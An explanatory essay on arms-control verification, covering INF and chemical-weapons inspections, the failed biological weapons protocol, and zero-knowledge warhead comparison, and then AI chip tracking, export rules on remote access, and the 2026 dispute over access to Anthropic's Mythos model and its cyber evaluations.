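The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of missiles that included the Soviet SS-20, but it let the Soviet Union go on making a larger missile, the SS-25, at a factory in Votkinsk, in the Ural Mountains. Under the treaty, about 30 Americans lived at the factory gate from 1988, while a Soviet team monitored a plant in Magna, Utah, in the same way. The Americans had to confirm that each missile that left by rail was not an SS-20, and the Soviet Union wanted them to do so without learning how it built the SS-25. Unlike UNSCOM's teams in Iraq, these inspectors worked under rules that set out in advance what they could measure.

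The Americans planned to look inside the railcars with CargoScan, an oversized X-ray machine. According to an official American history of the inspections, hosted online by the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet officials had to approve the machine's technical documents, equipment and operating procedures before scanning could begin. In February 1990 the Americans declared the machine ready, but the Soviet side disagreed and raised questions about the storage of magnetic tapes, joint operating procedures and the safety of the X-rays. Justin Lifflander, one of the inspectors, recalled in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) that Soviet officials also worried about what design details the X-rays might reveal. The question about tapes fits that worry, because inspectors could take a recorded image home and study it.

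On 1 March a railcar came out of the factory. The Americans measured it, confirmed that it held a missile and asked for a scan. The Soviet side refused, so the two teams moved the railcar into an inspection building and watched it together for eight days. On 9 March the American commander asked the Soviets to open the missile's canister, as the treaty allowed. The inspectors shone flashlights along the missile and made out three stages, whereas an SS-20 has two. The railcar then left without a scan, and two more followed the same day.

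The US secretary of state, James Baker, protested to his Soviet counterpart. Both governments sent experts to Votkinsk, where they spent five days on the procedures and the technology. According to the history hosted by FAS, they agreed on changes that addressed the Soviet concerns and still let CargoScan do what both governments had authorised. Scanning began by the end of March.

It helped that the Americans needed only to tell the two missiles apart. The number of stages was enough for that, while an X-ray of the whole missile could have revealed much more. As a fallback, the treaty let the inspectors look inside the canister while the diplomats argued.

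### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, gives its members much broader rights. A government that suspects another of cheating can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in that country, including undeclared ones. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) vote within 12 hours to stop it (Jonathan Tucker, *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, 2001).

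The suspected site might be an innocent military laboratory or drug factory with secrets of its own. The convention therefore provides for managed access, which means rules that let a host cover or withhold secrets while still answering the inspector's question. The treaty text in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets these deadlines:

| Time, counted from the inspectors' arrival in the country | What the host must have done or learned |
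|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before | Learned which site the inspectors want to see |
| 12 hours after | Begun recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours after | Accepted the boundary the accuser asked for, or proposed another that contains it |
| 36 hours after | Taken the inspectors to the site |
| 108 hours after | Let them inside |

With the minimum notice, a host that uses every permitted delay has five days between learning the location and letting inspectors in. In the meantime, inspectors watch the exits and can check departing trucks, but have no right to search people or private cars as they leave. A host would find it hard to remove a production line in that time, but a scientist could easily leave with a notebook. The inspection itself can last up to 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees.

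Once the inspectors are inside, the host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the treaty's lists and their breakdown products. An inspector may then learn that a sample contains no trace of a nerve agent without learning what the company makes.

Hosts can also let inspectors choose a set number of buildings, or rooms within a sensitive building, at random. Suppose a site has 20 rooms and the inspectors may enter any five. If the host is hiding something in one room, the inspectors have a 25% chance of picking it. If the illegal work takes up three rooms, their chance of entering at least one rises to about 60%. The host keeps 15 rooms closed but can't know in advance which ones, so it would have to clean up all 20 to be safe.

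A host that covers something must make every reasonable effort to show that what is covered has nothing to do with chemical weapons, for example by lifting part of the shroud or letting an inspector look in from the doorway. The host decides how much to lift. Inspectors who remain unconvinced can say so in their report, which must assess how much access they got.

Other rules limit what information leaves with the inspectors. The team can't include citizens of the accusing country or the accused one, and it can't keep irrelevant material. The host sees a draft of the final report and can ask the OPCW to keep confidential details out of it. But the accuser names an observer, who has the right to talk to the accuser's embassy throughout the inspection. The host controls what the observer sees, but has to assume that all of it will reach the accuser's government the same day.

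Within four years hosts were tightening these protections, even in routine inspections of chemical plants. Tucker reports that OPCW inspectors had to let host officials copy everything in their notebooks, laptops and cameras before leaving an industrial site. American officials defined plant boundaries so narrowly that inspectors could not verify the absence of banned chemicals.

### The exemptions in American law

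The United States went further in the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*, which put the treaty into effect at home. Under section 307, the president may refuse any inspection that "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". Another section forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad. Tucker identifies a third exemption, which sharply reduced the number of American plants subject to declaration and routine inspection.

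The act also guards against spying by inspectors. An FBI agent must accompany inspectors on every visit. If an inspector leaks a company's secrets and the US government has to pay damages, the inspector faces sanctions for at least ten years. A foreign government that knowingly encouraged such a leak faces sanctions for at least five. If the owner of a site refuses a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause.

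The warrant requirement is compatible with the treaty, which tells hosts to give the greatest access they can while respecting their constitutional rules on searches. The president's veto is much harder to justify. Managed access already lets a host protect military secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, but it obliges the host to admit the inspectors and find another way to answer their question. The ban on exporting samples matters less often, because inspectors bring their own equipment. However, *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, in Issues in Science and Technology, pointed out that analysis at an OPCW-certified laboratory could be crucial in a disputed case.

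Critics warned that other countries would copy the exemptions. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* noted that they might give other nations an excuse to adopt similar positions. By 2001, according to Tucker, India and Russia had "initiated steps to duplicate them", though this does not show that either country finished duplicating the exemptions.

There is better evidence that other governments used American delay as an excuse to withhold access themselves. The United States declared its chemical plants three years late, so inspectors could not visit them and most inspections took place at European companies. In 1999 European governments refused further inspections until Washington complied. Iran was late too, and Tucker says it was happy to hide behind the American example. Neither case involved governments copying a demand for access.

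No president has had the chance to veto a challenge inspection, because no member has requested one since the convention took effect in 1997 (OPCW, *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection*, 2025). American officials publicly accused Iran of keeping several thousand tons of chemical agents, but the United States never requested an inspection there. Tucker suggests that it may have been reluctant to reveal its intelligence, or afraid that Iran would demand an inspection in return. China, Russia, Iran and others had also begun to argue that a government must exhaust all other forms of consultation before requesting an inspection, which the treaty does not require.

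The OPCW has investigated chemical weapons in Syria and elsewhere under other arrangements, and it still trains inspectors for challenge inspections. But in May 2025, 51 members had not told it where an inspection team should enter their country. Managed access has often been used in ordinary plants and exercises, but never in the situation it was mainly designed for, in which one government accuses another and has inspectors sent to a site the accused did not choose.

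### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without any formal system for monitoring compliance, according to Zelicoff's *An Impractical Protocol*. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add declarations and visits, modeled largely on the Chemical Weapons Convention. They had a 218-page draft by July 2001, when the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States would not accept it even with changes.

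*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) argued that the inspection model for chemical weapons did not fit biology. The ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, so companies make them in a limited number of recognisable plants. Governments can list those plants and inspect them regularly, and an unlisted plant is itself suspicious. But almost any biological facility of some size could be used for weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and they changed often. Under the draft protocol, governments would declare a fraction of such sites and inspectors would visit a fraction of those. If both fractions were 1 in 20, for instance, the average site would have a 1 in 400 chance of a visit. A government hiding weapons work would also put it in a site it did not have to declare.

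Mahley also thought that managed access would protect less in biology. A plant's total capacity can show a competitor how big the market is, and the arrangement of ordinary equipment can show why the plant produces efficiently. To hide this, a company would have to cover a great deal, and inspectors might still infer it from what they saw. Heavy covering could also make an innocent company look guilty. The United States had the largest declared biodefence programme, and he said that the draft would put that programme's secrets at risk.

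Most other governments were unconvinced. Whitehair and Brugger, in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, cite an official close to the talks who said that no other country at the session opposed the protocol. Secretary of State Colin Powell suggested that the Clinton administration would probably have rejected it too. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated Clinton's biological weapons policy, replied that his administration would have "embraced" the protocol.

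At the congressional hearing where Mahley gave the testimony published as *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), former ambassador James Leonard conceded that the draft protocol was imperfect but argued that completing it would make Americans safer. Rosenberg had warned in an article for the Arms Control Association that rejecting it would be "a stunning mistake". Pearson, Dando and Sims called the rejection a huge mistake based on illogical assessments in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (2001).

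The American view that visits would be both risky and ineffective was at least consistent, since a visitor can pick up trade secrets in a vaccine factory and still miss a weapons programme in the next town. But Mahley went too far in concluding that no modification could help. A protocol didn't have to catch most cheats to be useful, because the alternative was a treaty with no inspections. Mahley himself saw value in investigating suspicious outbreaks of disease, and complained that other countries were trying to restrict such investigations.

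That September The New York Times revealed secret American research, including an effort to develop a modified strain of anthrax. The Pentagon said it planned to test its vaccine against the strain, according to the Arms Control Association's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*. Inspectors who found such work would have had trouble telling whether it was defensive, because a weapons programme would need the same strain. Managed access helps little here, since uncovering shrouded equipment wouldn't show what the work was for.

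Negotiators never finished the protocol. In *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*, Dando and Whitby (2025) found it hard to avoid concluding that two decades had been wasted.

### Information barriers

Nuclear warheads raise the same problem in an extreme form, because almost everything an inspector would want to measure is secret. Under their arms treaties, Washington and Moscow have mostly counted missiles, submarines and bombers, which are large enough to see. If a treaty required each side to dismantle warheads, either side could cheat by presenting a container with a dummy inside. Radiation measurements could expose the dummy, but they could also reveal a real warhead's shape, mass and composition.

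An information barrier is a device that measures something secret and shows the inspector only an agreed answer, not the measurements. It might be a sealed box containing a radiation detector and a small computer, with a red light and a green light on the outside. The green light might come on if the object contains more than a certain mass of weapons-grade plutonium.

The host must be sure that the box doesn't store or transmit its measurements. The inspector must be sure that the box really takes those measurements, and doesn't show green for every object or whenever a guard presses a hidden switch. Either side could remove its own doubts by building the box itself, but this would increase the other side's.

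The two sides can design the box together and keep it simple. They can also build several copies and let the inspector choose one at random for the test and another to take home and dismantle. This makes cheating risky for the host, but the inspector can examine only the other copy, because the box used in the test may still contain secret data and the host won't let it leave. Testing the box on known samples wouldn't reveal a hidden switch, because the switch would do nothing until someone used it and the output would look normal, as with Juniper's altered firewalls.

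The choice of test also matters, because a host could pass a test for plutonium by putting a lump of plutonium in the container and keeping the warhead. A stricter test compares the object with a "template", a record of the radiation from a warhead known to be real. But the box that makes the comparison must then store the template, which is one of the host's most sensitive secrets.

### Comparing warheads without measuring them

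In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to compare two warheads without recording the secret. Their paper in *Nature*, *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, applied an idea from cryptography called a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Some researchers hope to use such proofs to check claims about AI models.

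*ZKPs* (2020), a review of these methods, describes the warhead test in terms of photographic film. The host exposes a film with the negative image of a real warhead and seals it in a box. The inspector then takes a radiograph of the object on that film. If the object matches, the positive image fills in the negative and the film comes out a uniform grey.

The version with neutrons works in the same way. A source fires neutrons at the object, and an array of detectors on the far side counts those that get through. Suppose a real warhead gives 3,200 counts on average at one detector. The number is secret, because the pattern of counts across the array amounts to a picture of the warhead. The two sides agree that every detector should finish at 5,000, so the host secretly preloads this one with 1,800 counts before the test. The inspector sees only the total:

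$$1{,}800 + 3{,}200 = 5{,}000$$

Now suppose the object is a fake that lets through 10% fewer neutrons at that position, which gives 2,880 counts:

$$1{,}800 + 2{,}880 = 4{,}680$$

Neutron counts vary by chance, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the average, or about 71 for 5,000 counts. The fake falls short by 320 counts, or about 4.5 standard deviations, which would happen by chance roughly once in 300,000 tests.

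A match reveals nothing about the design because the inspector knew beforehand that the total should be about 5,000 at every position. At another position, the warhead might give 1,100 counts and the preload would be 3,900. An inspector could therefore have written down a convincing set of results without going near the warhead.

The host also has to disguise the random variation in the counts. If it loaded exactly 1,800 counts every time, only the 3,200 from the warhead would vary, with a standard deviation of about 57. An inspector who saw enough repeated tests could measure that variation and work back to 3,200. The host therefore uses neutrons for the preload too, so the preload also varies randomly around 1,800 and the total has a standard deviation of 71 whatever the warhead's design.

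A dishonest host could try to preload 2,120 counts, which would bring the fake up to 5,000. To prevent this, the test uses two objects, the one being inspected and a reference warhead that the inspector has good reason to think is real. The host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly assigns one set to each object. If the host has prepared one set for the real warhead and one for the fake, there is a 50% chance that the inspector mismatches them. The fake then shows 4,680 and the real warhead shows 5,320. If the two sides repeat the test ten times with fresh detectors, the host's chance of escaping detection every time is $1/2^{10}$, or about one in a thousand.

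A mismatch can reveal information about the real warhead. The shortfall of 320 is the difference between the fake and the real warhead at that position, and the shortfalls across the whole array form a picture of how the two objects differ. The inspector still can't tell whether 320 is 10% of 3,200 or 20% of 1,600. But if he later finds out what the fake was made of, he can calculate that it should have given 2,880 counts and add the missing 320 to get the real warhead's count of 3,200. A host can avoid this leak by not cheating. But an honest host could also reveal information if someone places a real warhead slightly out of line, because the largest errors will probably appear along its edges and show part of its outline.

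### Experiments and weaknesses

Physicists from Princeton and their colleagues built a working version of the test and described it in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). Their detectors contained tiny liquid droplets that turned into bubbles when neutrons struck them, and the researchers counted the bubbles. The detectors had no electronics, which removes much of the trouble with information barriers because there is no software in which to hide a switch or a memory. In tests, the system could tell whether two arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes were the same.

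Fast neutrons are better at detecting a change of shape than a change of isotope. Isotopes are forms of an element that differ in weight, and a bomb needs particular isotopes of uranium or plutonium. A host might therefore build a fake of the right shape from uranium that is useless for weapons. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes how a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology addressed this problem with high-energy X-rays, which each isotope absorbs and re-emits at its own energies. The beam passes through the object and then strikes a foil whose composition only the host knows, so the inspector sees the combined effect of the two. The group could distinguish stand-ins for a genuine warhead from hoaxes. Neither this experiment nor the neutron experiment used a real weapon.

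The preloaded detectors are a danger to the host because anyone who reads the 1,800 counts before the test can subtract them from 5,000 and get the secret. The host therefore has to guard the detectors as closely as the warhead, and the inspector has to be equally sure that nobody swaps them after he has made his random choice. The protocol keeps less hidden inside a machine than an information barrier does, but both sides still need seals, cameras and people to watch each other.

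Small differences are also hard to detect. A fake that is off by 1% gives 32 counts too few at the detector in the example, less than half a standard deviation. Catching it at that one position with the same confidence as before would take 100 times as many counts. A stricter limit would cause false alarms, since in an array of 1,000 detectors two or three will normally be more than three standard deviations off by chance. False alarms are a problem between rivals because the inspector will ask for another look and the host will suspect that he wants one for other reasons.

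The test also depends on the reference warhead being real. If the host supplies a fake as the reference, a second fake will match it. Inspectors could choose the reference at random from missiles on active duty, because a country is unlikely to arm its own missiles with dummies. That reasoning is persuasive, but this approach requires access to a deployed missile, which a military may dislike even more than the test.

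The comparison can't reveal how many warheads a country has kept elsewhere. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) covers the exchange of stockpile records, and one approach it cites is a "cryptographic escrow". A government would hand over an encrypted list of all its warheads and unlock entries one at a time as inspectors visited the sites. The encryption would prevent the government from changing the list after learning where the inspectors were going. The government could still leave a warhead off the list, and inspectors would discover this only by finding the warhead.

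## Tracking AI chips after export

New AI chips are easier to count than warheads because only a few factories can make them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) puts the number of advanced-chip factories in 2023 at fewer than two dozen. But chips are small, and dealers can resell them after export, so the government that approved the sale may have little idea where they go.

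The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since October 2022, because training an advanced model takes thousands of them. Smugglers get around the restrictions by buying through companies in other countries. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports tracking, cites a Reuters report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model on smuggled Blackwells, which were Nvidia's most advanced chips at the time.

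Tracking would not stop every evasion. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. Huawei had designed those chips itself, so it is very unlikely that it would have made them report their location to the US government.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a House committee passed a revised version in March 2026. The central clause, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that goes to a foreign country or changes hands inside one. As far as practicable, the mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of whether someone has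 illegally diverted the chip.

The mechanism need not be part of the chip. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed periodic audits at the buyer's premises, certificates from an American company that it still controls the chips, and location checks through a trusted server. It also let Commerce approve other methods. In June 2026, Huizenga (2026) offered a version under which Commerce would first assess which mechanisms could reveal that someone had illegally diverted or accessed a chip.

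Rehman objects that the audits need only be periodic and says they should be random or at very short notice. The criticism is fair because a dealer who knows the date could fill the racks with borrowed chips or empty cases and fool an auditor who only counts them. Rehman also thinks the one-year deadline is far too long, though Commerce could act sooner.

The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. Its supporters wanted to attach it and two related bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make chips.

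In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reported that the Senate's defence bill would probably include all three chip bills, but that the White House opposed them, according to Semafor. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first endorsed them on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. The final text was not yet out, and Congress still had to vote on it.

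In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, recalled Nvidia's staff telling him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

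### Measuring distance by delay

The most discussed form of tracking measures how long a chip takes to reply to a message. A landmark server, which is a computer at a known location, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key, and the server checks the signature and the reply time. Nobody can prepare the reply in advance because the number is new each time, and no other machine should have the key.

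Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to travel out and back, so if the reply takes $t$ milliseconds, the chip's distance $d$ from the server in kilometres is limited by

$$d \le \frac{200 \times t}{2}$$

A reply within 4 milliseconds means the chip is at most 400 km away. The true distance is probably shorter, since cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to sign.

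Suppose the server is in Singapore. Sanya, the nearest large Chinese city, is about 2,000 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. A 4-millisecond reply rules out Sanya, but it shows only that the chip is within 400 km, which includes Kuala Lumpur. A slow reply is even less informative, because a 25-millisecond reply could come from a chip in Sanya or from one in Singapore on a congested network.

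Replies to several servers narrow the area where a chip could be, because it must be within range of all of them. It is still hard to tell which side of a nearby border a chip is on. The Chinese city of Nanning is roughly 320 km from Hanoi, so a chip would have to reply to a server in Hanoi in under about 3.2 milliseconds to show that it is not in Nanning.

Smugglers need a chip to look closer to the server than it is, but delaying its replies only makes it look farther away. If they move a chip from Singapore to Shenzhen and relay the messages, the reply arrives too late. A private radio link would be faster than fibre, since radio waves travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond, but the chip would still have to be within 600 km of the server to meet the 4-millisecond limit. To hide a chip farther away than that, smugglers would have to extract its key and put the key in a machine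 near the server, or tamper with the server itself.

They could also disconnect the chip and let the checks fail. That would be a warning sign, but honest owners also switch chips off, and chips break. Someone would still have to visit the site to find out what had happened.

Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. Nvidia's H100 chip could run the check in the trusted execution environment it already has, a sealed area meant to keep code and data secret even from the machine's owner. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated the method on H100s. Ansari rates the software version as feasible soon, but thinks strong protection against tampering needs more research. That protection matters most if the buyer is a government, because its laboratories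 could work on extracting a key for as long as they liked.

### China's charge against the H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China, limiting its performance to meet American export rules. The US government had blocked sales of the chip in April and agreed in July to let them resume. The regulator alleged that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely, and told the company to explain itself and submit documents.

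The regulator offered little public evidence. It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips, and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. It published no code, test results or example of a chip being tracked or disabled. A bill in Congress is evidence of what its sponsors want in future chips. If anything, it suggests they didn't think the chips already on sale had such a function.

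Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer reply titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He argued that a kill switch built into a chip would be a flaw that hackers could discover and the owner could not remove. He said features for finding or wiping a lost phone are different because they are optional software that the user controls.

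Reber's argument about hackers is strong for shutdown functions. The hackers who broke into Juniper had also taken over a weakness that someone else designed, and a working kill switch would tempt anyone who wanted to disable a rival's data centres. A function that only reports location would give a hacker much less power.

The effect on Chinese purchases is hard to separate from other causes. Within weeks of the summons, Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia had told some suppliers to stop work on it. But Beijing also wanted to help Chinese chipmakers, and the Financial Times reported that officials were offended when the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, talked of getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

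China's position then softened. In January 2026 it let three of its largest technology companies buy the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. Officials evidently didn't think any risk of back doors ruled out every purchase. Faisal reported that by December Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under licence and had told investors to expect no revenue from China, although less advanced chips had earned it $2.4 billion there in the latest quarter.

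### Telling a tracker from a switch

Supporters of chip-based checks reply that reporting a chip's location is different from controlling the chip. When a chip signs a random number, it reveals roughly how far away it is, without letting anyone read the owner's data or stop the machine. The Center for AI Safety, in *The Chip Security Act*, maintains that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. But the clause it quotes only bars reading the act as requiring a mechanism that hinders the chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing means letting a chip work only in certain places). This would stop Commerce from using the act to demand a kill switch, but it wouldn't stop a manufacturer from adding one or Congress from requiring one later.

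Opponents think even location checks are dangerous. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that they could compromise the systems that depend on the chips. The code that answers a landmark server must accept messages from outside, and a mistake in it could let an intruder in. A central record of chip locations would also be worth stealing, since it would show where American allies keep their computing power. But these objections apply to one way of complying with the bill, and Commerce could choose audits instead.

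A Chinese buyer would want to confirm from the chip itself that it allows reporting but not control. Ansari describes proposals to build the security processor from open-source designs, so that outsiders can study how it works. An engineer in Beijing could read the design and find no shutdown command. As with Huawei's source code, the engineer would then have to confirm that the product matched what the chipmaker had published. The chip can issue an attestation, a signed statement about which code it is running, but the chipmaker, which is the party under suspicion, controls the keys that make the statement trustworthy.

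Examining the hardware isn't a reliable alternative. One published design for an off-switch, which Ansari attributes to Petrie, uses blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each, while an H100 has 80 billion transistors. Petrie would spread thousands of these blocks across the chip to make them hard to remove, but a secret switch might need only one block, about a two-millionth of the chip. As with the sealed boxes for checking warheads, the buyer could take one chip apart and find nothing while another chip had the switch. Ordinary tests wouldn't detect it.

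A buyer can learn more by controlling the chip's connections. Some proposed off-switches stop the chip when a new licence fails to arrive, and the buyer could test for one by disconnecting the chip and seeing whether it keeps working. Disconnecting the chip also blocks any off-switch that waits for a command over the network. But the chip must be online to answer location checks, and one of the supposedly random numbers sent in those checks could be the command.

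The buyer could block that route with a gateway that mixes a random number into each challenge before passing it to the chip. The gateway would send that number back with the reply, so the landmark server could still check the signature. This would make it very hard to send a chosen command through the check, provided the gateway let in no other messages. However, a firmware update could add a shutdown function, and a shutdown timer set at the factory would need no message. Buyers can make remote control harder, but they can't prove that a chip has no hidden switch.

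This makes Chinese suspicion more reasonable than the regulator's evidence did. Brass and Aarne, whose work supports the case for cheap location checks, also describe "region locking", which disables a chip if nobody can verify where it is. Ansari thinks many states would find it unacceptable for one country to hold such power. Sharing the power among several governments might help, but nobody has worked out in detail how to do so.

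Nvidia has moved towards tracking. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool for customers to monitor their chips. On 30 November 2026 it said it would make the tool compulsory outside the United States for "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI computing. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), the tool verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. The new requirement doesn't contradict Nvidia's denial about the H20, since it concerns software and came 16 months later. But Reber had defended phone-tracking features because they were optional, and Nvidia's tool is no longer optional for these customers.

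### Renting chips abroad

A chip can pass every location check while a company in Beijing uses it over the internet. At the December hearing, Scott cited reports of Chinese developers using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand this way (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). American export controls had not generally prohibited it. BIS had concluded in 2009 that export rules did not cover supplying computing power through the cloud, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

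A new rule narrowed that exemption on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

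Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. Data centres that work together over a network count as one. The rule also applies if an operator obtains chips for another purpose and later switches them to this use. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

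The licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows about the data centre's customers, so data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must check whether people or companies in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control those customers. If a start-up in Singapore belongs to a Cayman Islands company whose parent is in Hangzhou, the operator has to trace the ownership to Hangzhou. Because the rule covers computing power provided "to or for" Chinese companies, operators also have reason to ask whether a customer is renting on someone else's behalf.

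Operators may also need to know something about what customers run on the chips. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products, so an operator that relies on the exemption needs some basis for believing the customer is running one. Checking that claim from the chips' activity is a separate, harder problem.

A Chinese company could still split its work among ten unconnected data centres, each of which could rent it 700 H100s and stay below the threshold. Training one model across all ten would be difficult, but Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. BIS has made splitting work this way harder in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil by requiring licences for advanced chips whatever their use, except for American-owned companies that meet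 reporting requirements.

Operators can't avoid the rule by not asking questions, because American export law treats awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it. But an operator who asks may receive convincing false documents, and operators usually can't see whom their competitors serve.

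## The 2026 dispute over who may test Mythos

AI developers rent out their models over the internet. In 2026 governments argued over access to Anthropic's Mythos family of models. Some officials wanted to test the models, others wanted to use them to find flaws in their own networks, and the US government wanted a say in which foreigners could do either.

### A restricted release

Anthropic announced the first version, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April and said the model could outperform humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company kept it off general sale but gave selected companies and agencies access to use it through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix vulnerabilities in their own systems. The European Conservative's *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Access to Restricted “Mythos” AI Model* reported that 40 institutions had access that spring, all in the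 United States and Britain.

AISI also got early access, but to evaluate the model. Its task was to find out whether Mythos was a step change in hacking ability, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The institute had tested models' hacking skills since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier models.

The AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In a "capture-the-flag" challenge, a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. The other test uses an imitation corporate network that AISI built, called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding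 in 3 of 10 attempts and completing an average of 22 steps. The next best model averaged 16. Shah's (2026) *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that in May a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second network that the first version had failed to take over.

AISI cautioned that its networks were easier targets than real ones, because nobody was defending them and the model wasn't penalised for setting off alarms. The tests therefore showed that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, but not whether it could beat good defences. Artificial networks also had an advantage that AISI didn't mention. Flaws in them are of no use to British intelligence, so the tests served only as evaluation. But AISI's staff could presumably have used the same model to look for flaws in real software.

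### Requests from China and Europe

That spring, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic officials for access to Mythos at a closed-door meeting in Singapore hosted by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute. The officials refused. White House National Security Council staff were alarmed when they heard about the exchange, according to TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which summarised a New York Times report.

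US officials told the Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. They may have been right, but the setting doesn't settle the question. The meeting was a "Track 2" dialogue, an unofficial discussion that often comes before formal talks. The Chinese government might have sent someone it could disown to see how Anthropic would react, but a researcher curious about a widely discussed model could also have asked without instructions. The officials may have had intelligence they couldn't publish, but outsiders can't check their claim. It also isn't clear whether the representative wanted to test Mythos or use it.

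The European Union was shut out too. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the European Commission. They warned that EU rules were not ready for AI hacking tools and called for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to get access. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice.

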